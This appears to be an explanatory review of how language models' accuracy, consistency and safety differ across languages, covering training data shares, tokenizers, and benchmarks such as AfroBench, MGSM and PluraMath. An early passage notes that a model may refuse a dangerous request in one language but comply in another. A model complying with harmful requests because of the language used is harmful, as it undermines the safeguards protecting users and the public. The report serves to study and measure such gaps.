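# How language model accuracy, consistency and safety vary across languages

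## Accuracy, consistency and safety across languages: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People can question most current models in dozens of languages, and the answer can depend on the language they use. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from film dubbing. Tobias Meister is the usual German voice of Brad Pitt. German web pages repeat this fact, so a modern model should produce it when asked in German. Pages in other languages hardly mention it, and the same model may fail on the same question in English or Korean. German is the source language of this fact, the language in which people have mainly recorded it. English and Korean are target languages, the other languages in which someone might ask about it.

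These differences extend beyond trivia to math and safety. A model may solve an arithmetic problem in English but get it wrong in Swahili, or refuse a dangerous request in one language but comply in another. The causes begin with how developers build these models.

### How a model comes to handle many languages

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters). The model picks up every language in that text to some degree.

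The supply of web text is very uneven across languages. English alone accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's August 2026 post *How well does AI speak your language?* W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives a similar figure for the same month, 49.5% of websites. *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, instead puts English at about 20% of web content and Chinese at 19%. OBDILCI objects in *English@Web* that W3Techs assigns each site a single language, so a site with pages in thirty languages can count as English. The objection is fair, but OBDILCI's own figure is an indirect estimate that assumes content roughly follows the number of speakers online, so it will tend to favour languages with many users.

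The dispute matters less for language models than it might seem, because developers train them on what web crawlers collect. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) sampled 100,000 documents from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. English made up 43% of the sample, Russian 10% and German 6%, and no other language made up much more than 5%.

Developers then skew the mixture further. Few of them publish its composition, so Takase and Honda estimated it for several open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and retrain. They had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and measured each language's share of the output, assuming that a model's spontaneous output resembles its training text. English made up about 92% for Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, with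 Chinese taking most of the rest for Qwen. These numbers are rough, because the researchers checked the method against the published mixture of an older model, Llama 2, by comparing the ranking of languages rather than exact percentages. The Llama figure is consistent with *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which gives the multilingual share of Llama 3's training data as 8%. Another developer reports in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) that multilingual text in about 30 languages made up 4% of its pretraining data.

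*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains that developers protect English performance first because English text is abundant, varied and often of good quality, and because most applications are in English.

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text available for training and testing models, and a low-resource language has little. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, but mC4, an older and widely used web collection, held only 600,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of Javanese, compared with 2.7 trillion of English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The text available in low-resource languages also tends to be of lower quality. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) lists both scarcity and poor quality as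 handicaps for languages such as Swahili and Burmese.

Researchers use the label "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that papers in the field had applied it or a similar term to 1,073 languages, which have anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Some studies count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, which includes Korean and Arabic. Readers therefore need to check which languages the researchers tested when interpreting a finding about "low-resource languages".

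A tokenizer cuts text into the tokens a model reads and writes. In a common design, developers start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample stay split into several. Since one tokenizer usually serves all languages, the same content takes more tokens in an underrepresented language. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) aims to reduce this disadvantage.

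*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) compares token counts for the same passages in English and Nepali. The tokenizer used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.24 tokens per English word and 6.98 per Nepali word, so 1,000 tokens hold about 800 words of English but only 140 of Nepali. Prompt length and the amount of training text are both measured in tokens. GPT-4o's newer tokenizer reduced the Nepali figure to 2.32. Scarce data explains only part of the gap. Many tokenizers also use a rule from GPT-2 that splits a word wherever a character is not a letter. Nepali writes most of its vowels as marks attached to consonants, and the Unicode standard does not class these marks as letters, so the rule splits words at them. Tokenizers never merge pieces across these splits, so adding more Nepali text to the training data cannot remove them.

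Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests, largely through example conversations and feedback on its replies. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as still predominantly English-centric. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Llama 3's safety tuning covered eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Its pretraining text included many more.

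In languages with less training text, a model therefore depends on cross-lingual transfer, which means using in one language what it learned from text in another. Goldman and colleagues describe two ways this could work. The model might store a fact in a form not tied to any one language, or it might in effect translate while it answers. A fact about film dubbing, a method of long division and a habit of refusing dangerous requests may not all transfer equally well.

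### What researchers measure

The accuracy gap between two languages is the difference in a model's share of correct answers when it answers the same questions in both. If a model gets 85 of 100 questions right in English and 70 in Hausa, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. The simplest measure, which *MuBench* (2025) uses, is the share of questions on which the model's first choice is the same in two languages.

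The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If a model declines 95 of 100 such requests in English and 80 of their translations, its refusal rate is 15 percentage points lower in translation. This rate needs more careful interpretation than the other two measures because a model could reach 100% by refusing everything, including harmless questions, and a reply that is not a refusal may still be too garbled to help anyone do harm.

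Agreement across languages is also not always the goal. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, describe a British user who asks an open question about literature and gets an answer about Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They count this as a fault because the model had information about the user and the language overrode it. Without that information, a guess from the language might have been reasonable. In medicine, the assumption that one answer fits every country can go unnoticed. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes multilingual tests that use the answers of Spanish physicians as the standard in every language, although nobody had consulted physicians elsewhere.

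### How the tests work

All these comparisons need a parallel test, a set of questions with the same meaning in several languages. Usually someone writes the questions in one language, translates them by machine and has people check the result. Literal translation is often not enough. Goldman and colleagues had to change a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" to specify the Israeli version, because a reader of the Korean translation couldn't have known which version was meant. A bad translation lowers the score in one language, which looks just like a weakness of the model. Even a good translation reflects the interests of the people who wrote the original. Takase and Honda give the example of a widely translated English test with questions on US history and US law.

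Many of the questions are closed-book, meaning the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search. These questions help test whether a model can use knowledge learned in one language when answering in another. Other experiments supply documents, sometimes including sources in two languages that contradict each other. Researchers can use these conflicting sources to look for a query-language preference, a tendency to follow the source written in the language of the question.

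Researchers then have to grade the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. For free-form answers, researchers often use a model judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reply and usually some reference text, and decides whether the reply is correct. The judge's accuracy also varies across languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) classifies how a verdict can change when the same material is presented in another language instead of English. The judge may start to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, or it may correct a mistake of either kind that it made in English. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in both English and Hausa, and the judge grades the English answers correctly but wrongly rejects ten of the correct Hausa answers. The published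 result would show a ten-point accuracy gap caused entirely by the grading.

### Why accuracy and consistency are separate

A model can score equally well in two languages and still give different answers to many of the same questions. Suppose each of 100 questions has one correct answer, and the model gets 80 right in each language. The accuracy gap is zero, but how often its answers agree depends on which 20 questions it gets wrong in each language.

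| The 20 errors in each language | Right in both | Right in one only | Wrong in both | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Ten questions in common, same wrong answers there | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| No questions in common | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

In the last row, a person who asks in only one of the languages still gets 80 right answers. But on 40 questions, switching languages would have turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Forty is the maximum because each language has only 20 errors. Resck and colleagues make the same point with a model that scores 60%, whose answers could disagree on up to 80 questions in 100. A perfectly accurate model has to be perfectly consistent, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes. So when a repair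 raises both accuracy and consistency, the gain in consistency may be only a by-product of the gain in accuracy.

A model can be consistent across languages without being accurate. If it gets half its answers wrong but gives the same answers in every language, it is fully consistent. Getting the same answer in French and German is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it seems, because both replies come from the same parameters, and possibly from the same inaccurate web page.

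Researchers have adjusted the simple measure to deal with this. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) counts only the claims a model judges correctly in English and asks what share it also judges correctly in the other language. Applied to the table, that gives 100% for the first two rows, 87.5% for the third and 75% for the fourth, and a model earns nothing for repeating an error. Resck and colleagues, who work with questions that may have no correct answer, build on a standard statistic that corrects for chance:

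κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a model picks each of four options equally often, chance alone produces 25% agreement, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a κ of about 0.73. Without a correction for chance, a model that always picked the first option would look perfectly consistent.

### From one language to another

Most users cannot run any of these checks, because they ask in one language and see one answer. The model's confidence would help them if it were well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the model is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. But a model that is well calibrated in English may not be well calibrated in other languages.

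The same limit applies to nearly everything known about these systems. Takase and Honda observe that the major test sets are predominantly in English. Many other languages have few or no comparable tests, and Massoud and Ahmadi argue that when a language is missing from the tests, nobody can verify a claim that a model handles it. People who use such a language have to judge the model by its results in other languages. They have some reason to rely on those results, since the same parameters produce all the answers and some learning transfers between languages. But they also have reason to be cautious, because languages differ in how much training text they have, how the tokenizer splits it and how much attention they received in post-training, and a good record supports trust only within the range of cases it covers.

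## Accuracy in low-resource languages: Kazakh, Mongolian and African languages

### Kazakh and Mongolian

Kazakh has about 19 million speakers and Mongolian about 6 million, and few researchers have tested language models in either. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compared eight models on 50 questions written for the study. Ten questions cover general facts, ten reasoning, ten technical topics, and twenty Kazakh and Mongolian culture. Human translators prepared matching versions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian.

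Each model answered all the questions in all three languages. It then answered the Kazakh and Mongolian versions again, with instructions to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This gave five conditions and 2,000 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses using a sheet of accepted answers, with up to two marks each for accuracy, fluency and completeness. A reply in the wrong language got zero for fluency. The table gives the averages for all eight models, as percentages of the maximum.

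| Condition | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.7 | 78.5 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Kazakh, direct | 76.9 | 65.5 | 89.0 | 76.1 |
| Kazakh, through English | 77.2 | 67.1 | 88.6 | 76.0 |
| Mongolian, direct | 74.0 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| Mongolian, through English | 74.6 | 64.8 | 86.6 | 72.5 |

The total score was 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Accuracy alone was 13.0 points lower in Kazakh and 15.8 points lower in Mongolian.

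Cohere's Aya Expanse accounts for more than half of the drop in the total. It scored 82.3% in English, 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. It often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language, and its Mongolian was garbled. Without it, the gaps shrink to about 6 points for Kazakh and 8 for Mongolian. Cohere lists 23 languages for Aya Expanse, including neither Kazakh nor Mongolian. Beibitkhan treats the result as the failure of a model built for more than 100 languages, but that description fits an earlier model, Aya-101.

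Among the other seven models, the five that learned mainly from English text (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) lost 4.0 points in Kazakh and 4.9 in Mongolian. The two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, started from nearly the same English score but lost 12.0 and 15.9.

Aya Expanse also accounts for nearly all of the lost fluency, so the other seven models were more fluent in Mongolian than the table's average indicates. If they had scored 100% and Aya Expanse zero, the average would have been exactly the published figure of 87.5%. Even on the most generous reading of Aya Expanse's total, the other seven must have averaged at least 98% for fluency. Yet their average for accuracy and completeness was 11 or 12 points lower than in English, and such fluent text would have given users little warning of the drop.

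The test has only fifty questions, so each is worth two points of a model's score, and the 4.0-point loss in Kazakh equals two questions per model. Scores fell in both languages for the English-trained models, the Chinese models and Aya Expanse, which makes the direction believable, but another set of fifty questions could easily have moved the figures by several points. The judge adds further uncertainty because it may grade Mongolian less reliably than English, and it comes from the same developer as one of the models it graded.

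Going through English hardly helped. The average total rose by 0.4 points in Kazakh and 0.6 in Mongolian. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 together gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, while the five English-trained models lost about a point. Beibitkhan suggests that the English-trained models already work through English internally and so gain nothing from doing so explicitly. This may be right, but the experiment is too small to show it. The two models' 2.2-point gain amounts to 13 marks out of 600, which two or three questions could account for.

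### AfroBench: 64 African languages

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader test that combines 22 datasets in 64 African languages. Its 15 tasks range from labeling parts of speech to answering science questions. The researchers have kept adding models, the latest from April 2025. On the full test, GPT-4o averaged 59.6 out of 100, Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.5 and the best open-weight model, Gemma 2 27B, 47.7.

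Results varied greatly by task. GPT-4o scored 85.7 on easy science questions, 74.8 on sorting texts by topic and 40.7 on picking out the names of people, places and organizations. It scored 60.4 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. These scores are hard to interpret without an English comparison, which AfroBench-Lite, a reduced version of AfroBench, provides for seven tasks and 14 African languages.

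| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African average | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing what a user wants | 86.2 | 78.4 | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 89.2 | 83.0 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 89.2 | 66.3 | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 84.3 | 70.3 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
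| School mathematics | 88.8 | 57.3 | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| All seven tasks, including translation | 85.1 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |

For GPT-4o, the gap is 6 to 8 points on text classification and more than 20 on inference, factual recall and calculation. A few familiar words may be enough to classify a news item as "health", while an inference can depend on the ending of one verb. A model that classifies Hausa messages well may therefore still be a poor source of information in Hausa.

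Scores also varied across the 14 languages and were higher for languages with more available text. Swahili, with about 2.4 gigabytes of collected web text, did best, and Wolof, with about 5 megabytes, did worst. The full test has little data for many of the other languages. Only 13 of them appear in ten or more datasets, while 44 appear in five or fewer.

The test gives the models two advantages that they lack when someone writes entirely in Wolof and asks only once. Ojo and colleagues wrote the instructions in English and gave only the material itself in the African language. For most tasks, they also tried five wordings of the instructions and reported the best result. GPT-4o's best score on MMLU was 60.4, while its average over the five wordings was 55.3.

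Other scores look too low. Llama 4 Maverick got 11.2% on the English MMLU questions, although guessing among four options would yield about 25%. The model probably did not put its answers in the form that the scoring software expected, since lack of knowledge cannot explain a score so far below chance. The same problem may explain why GPT-4.1 scored only 71.4% on these questions, while GPT-4o scored 88.0%.

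### How far the gap has narrowed

The gap between English and African languages can shrink without much improvement in African languages. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the overall gap between English and the African average fell from 19.1 points to 14.0, but only one of those five points came from better results in African languages, and the rest came from a lower English score. Progress is clearer in Google's Gemma models. From Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, which is the same size, the African average rose from 43.5 to 52.6 while the English score barely changed.

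OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the accuracy of four models, language by language, on English and translated versions of ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 83.5 | 76.9 | 86.5 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 28.8 | 58.5 | 75.4 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 27.4 | 42.7 | 71.4 |
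| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 30.0 | 37.4 | 70.0 |
| Yoruba | 27.3 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 65.8 |

GPT-3.5 scored near the level of guessing in Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, and far below it in Amharic, where it must often have failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4 improved greatly in Swahili but stayed close to guessing in the other four African languages, where the large gains came with GPT-4o. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the gap to English fell from 74 points to 23 in Amharic, from 54 to 19 in Hausa, from 53 to 29 in Yoruba and from 18 to 8 in Swahili. OpenAI used about 500 questions in each language, enough to rule out chance as the cause of such large changes.

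Later results suggest smaller gaps between languages. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a trade-press report, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on MMLU questions translated by professionals. The version that reasons before answering did marginally better than the earlier o3 in Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in French, German and Spanish. An undated page from an AI vendor, Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A*, reports that the company's own model scored 83.9% in Yoruba, 89.8% in Swahili and 93.0% in Brazilian Portuguese on a translated MMLU. On those figures, Swahili has nearly caught up with the large European languages, but Yoruba is still about nine points behind.

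Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model, averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives only the average for this test. One language could still be far below it, since 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last would also average 94.0%. There cannot be many such languages, because if ten had remained at 63%, GPT-4o's African average on a similar test, the other 32 would have needed to average more than 100%. The wide gaps of 2024 have therefore closed for most of the languages on that test.

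The language-by-language results from OpenAI and Interfaze don't cover Wolof, Kazakh or Mongolian, so the progress in Swahili and Amharic may not extend to them. The tests are also multiple-choice, and picking the right option in Yoruba is easier than writing a correct and complete answer. Beibitkhan found the largest losses in completeness, which multiple-choice tests don't measure.

### Why some languages score lower

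The contrast between Swahili and Wolof suggests that scarce text is the main cause of the gaps in accuracy. Languages also differ in script and grammar, but *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a research review by Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), concludes that the gaps rarely reflect the inherent difficulty of a language. It attributes most of the apparent difficulty to how developers encode text, split it into tokens and allocate training between languages.

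Computers store an English letter in one byte, an Arabic letter in two and a Chinese character in three. The English word "thanks" and its Kazakh equivalent, "рахмет", both have six letters, but "thanks" takes six bytes and "рахмет" takes twelve because it is written in Cyrillic. If a developer allots the same number of bytes of training text to each language, the model is trained on less Kazakh than English.

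The tokenizer makes up for this mainly in languages that are common in its sample. At the rates Regmi and colleagues measured, GPT-4's tokenizer uses about 12 tokens for a ten-word English sentence and about 70 for a ten-word Nepali one. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses about 23 for the Nepali sentence, so about two-thirds of the 70 tokens were due to the design of the earlier tokenizer.

Tokenization also interacts with grammar. Kazakh forms long words by adding endings to a stem. For example, "үй" means "house", "үйлер" means "houses" and "үйлерімізде" means "in our houses". A tokenizer that splits words between these parts gives the model the same stems and endings repeatedly, rather than unrelated fragments that obscure the pattern. Two early studies, of 21 and 50 languages, found that models did worse on languages with rich word endings, which seemed to show that such languages were harder. But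 in later research cited by Shani and colleagues, the relationship became much weaker once researchers controlled for tokenization and for the amount of text the model had effectively been trained on.

The argument convincingly counters the idea that some languages are too complex for these models, but it explains wrong answers less completely. Much of the reviewed research measures how well a model predicts text, and a model could predict Kazakh sentences well without having learned the facts that a Kazakh user asks about. Most of the languages in AfroBench also use the Latin alphabet, where the difference in bytes is small. Developers can choose how much weight to give the text people have put online, but no sampling method can turn 5 megabytes of Wolof into 2.4 gigabytes.

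Languages also compete within a single model. *Lost in Translation* (2023) holds that multilingual models "do not and cannot work equally well in all languages". It argues that each added language leaves less room for the particular traits of the others, so improving Hindi may make English worse. Shani and colleagues accept that very different languages can interfere with one another when they share parameters, but they think developers can reduce the problem, for example by reserving some parameters for particular languages or groups of languages. The 94.0% average for Claude Fable 5.1 supports the more optimistic view, at least for multiple-choice knowledge. Exactly equal performance may still be impossible, but the remaining differences can become small enough not to matter much in practice.

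### Languages that beat English

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension in 12 languages and found that English did not come first, even though it has the most training text. The 40 test items require almost no knowledge. In one, the model reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the English items into their native languages. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered each item with a single word, three times in each of 40 runs, and 40 native speakers of each language took the same test.

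None of the three models scored highest in English. GPT-4o got 94% in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 89% in Italian, against 82% in English. DeepSeek-V3 got 93% in Italian and 75% in English. Grok-3 came closest to doing best in English, with 91% against 92% in Spanish, a difference too small to be meaningful. The Catalan result is the most informative, because GPT-4o scored ten points higher in Catalan than in English even though far less text exists in Catalan.

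The models did worst in Japanese, scoring between 51% and 59%, which is little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Native speakers of Japanese scored 98%, so the questions were clear enough. Speakers of the other languages scored between 94% and 97%, so poor adaptation of the questions is unlikely to have produced the differences between models.

The reasons remain uncertain. Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, while closeness to English had a weaker or opposite effect. But they chose Spanish as a reference point partly because the models had done so well in it, which makes the correlation less surprising. They also found that languages with more speakers did better, mainly among those that do not use the Latin alphabet. But the number of speakers is a poor substitute for the amount of training text, and 12 languages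 are too few to separate the effects of script, family and size. The researchers suggest that current tokenizers may suit Romance languages particularly well, but did not test this.

*Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (2024), an earlier comparison, found instead that all of the open-weight models tended to answer basic questions best in English, although some did about as well in up to 20 other languages. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow a sentence about John and Mary better in Spanish and still have learned more facts from English text. English is a reasonable guess for a model's strongest language when the question depends on widely published knowledge, but a weaker one when the task is to understand what the user has just written. All three models in the 12-language test are now old.

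### More data and its limits

The best evidence that more data would help comes from AfroBench, which compared large models with much smaller ones trained on labeled examples of each task, where suitable training data existed. The small models averaged 70.4, 11.5 points above the best large model. In labeling parts of speech, they reached 89.4, against 62.8 for GPT-4o. The large models date from 2024 and current ones may have caught up, but a few thousand well-prepared examples clearly made up for having much less general training.

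Training an existing model further on raw text has had more mixed results. LLaMaX, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to 100 languages, scored 1.4 points higher on AfroBench than the original. AfroLlama, a version of the same model focused on five African languages and English, scored 19.3, compared with 28.6 for the original. AfroLlama scored zero on labeling parts of speech, so the extra training may have damaged its ability to follow instructions.

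A third approach is to build a model for one language from the start. For *SozKZ*, Tukenov (2026) trained a family of small models on 9 billion tokens of Kazakh, with a tokenizer made for the language. The largest, with 600 million parameters, sorted Kazakh texts by topic more accurately than every multilingual model of up to 2 billion parameters in the comparison. This is an efficient use of scarce resources, but its accuracy was only 25.5%. GPT-4o averaged 83.0% on the same test in 14 African languages. For now, a Kazakh speaker is more likely to get correct answers from a large general model than from a small Kazakh one.

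Funders have mostly paid for data and tools. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months to Masakhane, an African research organization, for models and tools intended to serve a billion people who mainly speak African languages, or about half a US cent per person. In May 2026 Dastin reported for Reuters that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation would support better collection and labeling of African-language data and release the results publicly so that other developers could use them. Anthropic puts the whole partnership at $200 million over four years, in grants, usage credits and technical support. The partnership also covers health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, so only part of that amount will go to languages.

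Releasing a dataset publicly addresses the common worry that a single company will keep what speakers of these languages contribute. It does not settle the larger objection that supplying data is different from including people. *Lost in Translation* argues that when developers have to trade one language off against another, they have commercial reasons to neglect languages whose speakers are poorer, have less political influence or live outside the company's main markets. A free dataset makes it cheaper to serve those speakers but does not make them a priority. Developers still decide how much weight the new text gets in training, whether to change a tokenizer that splits it badly, and which languages to test before release.

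A model trained to cover many languages can still perform poorly in them. Aya-101 was trained for about 100 languages, and on AfroBench-Lite it scored 76.0% at sorting African-language texts by topic, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But on MMLU in African languages it scored 30.3%, barely above guessing. It also did poorly on the English version, at 42.8%, so its weakness was partly in general ability, which more Hausa or Yoruba text would not have fixed.

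The case for public tests is stronger than the case for data alone, because tests let outsiders see whether a developer has used the data well. But tests need continuing support, because developers replace their models several times a year and someone has to pay to test each replacement. Ojo and colleagues spent about $6,200 in access fees to run AfroBench on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a set of open-weight models, and they name cost as a reason for leaving other models out.

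## Mathematical reasoning in translated tests

School mathematics produced GPT-4o's widest gap between English and African languages in AfroBench. Researchers like to use mathematics for such comparisons because the right answer doesn't depend on the language or country. The answer is also usually a number, so a simple program can grade it without a model judge. If a model solves a problem in English but fails it in Swahili, this indicates that it understood the Swahili text less well or reasoned less well about it only if the two problems are the same and the program reads both answers correctly.

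### The errors in MGSM

For several years the usual test was MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math). Freda Shi and colleagues built it in 2022 from 250 English school problems, which professionals translated into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. PaLM, a large Google model from that time, averaged 55%. Recent models average above 90%.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, first ran 11 models on MGSM with one attempt per question and a grading program from the data-science website Kaggle. All 11 did best in English, but the other languages ranked in an unexpected order. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French, which has far more training text than Swahili. Most of the other models also did unusually badly in French. Because the models came from different developers, this shared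 weakness suggests that the test itself may be at fault.

Some of the translations were wrong. In one English problem, a glass costs $5, but "every second glass" costs 60% of that. In the German version, each additional glass gets the discount. Ten glasses would cost $40 in English and $32 in German, so a model that read the German correctly would be marked wrong. Another German question asks how many girls are in the Girl Scouts, while the English asks how many are not. Some mistakes did little harm. Most models worked out the intended day when one German problem had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday".

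The English originals also had faults, and Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 problems. In one, Adrien's salary is 30% higher than Lylah's, but the expected answer is correct only if hers is 30% lower than his. If Adrien earns $40,000, Lylah earns $30,769 under the first wording and $28,000 under the second. Another problem, about how long it takes to peel and cut 60 potatoes, doesn't specify minutes or seconds.

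The grading program caused the remaining problems. It searched the reply for the word "Answer", or its equivalent in the other language, and took the last number after it. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, which suits English, but French and German use the two marks the other way round. The program therefore read "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2, and a price of "12,00" as 1200. Some models also answered Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, which the program did not convert, so it marked correct answers wrong.

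Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the grading, then reran the same models with the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the corrections.

| Model | English | French | German | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 93.6 → 99.6 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 82.4 → 98.8 | 93.6 → 100.0 | 90.4 → 98.8 | 94.4 → 99.2 |
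| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 100.0 | 94.0 → 99.6 | 95.6 → 99.2 | 93.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 92.0 → 97.2 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 92.0 → 98.8 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 75.6 → 81.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.4 → 97.2 | 79.2 → 93.2 | 87.2 → 93.6 | 74.0 → 85.6 | 81.2 → 85.2 |

Better grading raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4, which left the score 1.2 points, or three questions, below its English score. For Gemma 3 27B in Bengali, better grading alone raised the score from 45.2% to 86.4%. For GPT-5 in German and Japanese, better grading made no difference, and the whole improvement came from the corrected questions.

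The way the researchers searched for bad translations favored strong models. Nobody checked all 2,500 translations by hand. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and tested whether models could solve the new version. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the original. They could have put a correctly translated but difficult question through the same process until the models solved it, so scores close to 100% were partly a product of the method.

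The new grading program doesn't have this problem, because it changes only how the answers are read. With that change alone, GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, 4.0 lower in German and 7.6 lower in French. Bad translations, unlike scarce training text, can explain why it did worse in French than in Swahili. The main finding therefore still stands, although the final scores are probably slightly too high.

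It holds up much less well for the smaller models. Gemma 3 12B's gap to English shrank from 15.2 points to 4.0 in French, but only from 13.2 to 12.0 in Swahili. GPT-OSS 20B still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English. GPT-5 solved 98.4% of the same Swahili questions under the same grading, so the questions do not explain these Swahili gaps. Peter and colleagues also conclude that weaker models may have real difficulties in some languages. They add that MGSM has become too easy for the strongest models, and that a harder test might still reveal gaps in those models.

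### PluraMath: harder problems in 18 more languages

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. It extends *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which has 125 problems at each of four levels, from school to olympiad, in 18 mostly high-resource languages. *PluraMath* adds another 18 languages, ranging from Hindi, with about 600 million native speakers, to Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 7,000.

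Translation programs produced the first drafts. Native speakers, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, then checked every problem. They revised all 500 in Kazakh and Uzbek, but only 14 in Ukrainian and fewer than ten in Odia, a language of eastern India. Some of this variation may reflect how strict the checkers were, since only one person checked the Odia translations. Checkers also found errors in *PolyMath* itself. In one German problem, someone works "35 weeks per week", and a Russian one doesn't specify that the answer should be an annual salary.

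Hämmerl and colleagues tested 27 models in the new languages and in English, German, Russian and Spanish. They combined the percentage of correct answers at each level into one score that gives most weight to the hardest problems:

score = (easiest + 2 × second level + 4 × third level + 8 × hardest) / 15

Scores averaged 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in the four high-resource ones. The difference was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish but reached 4.86 in Amharic and in Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia. Languages with more digital resources generally ranked higher.

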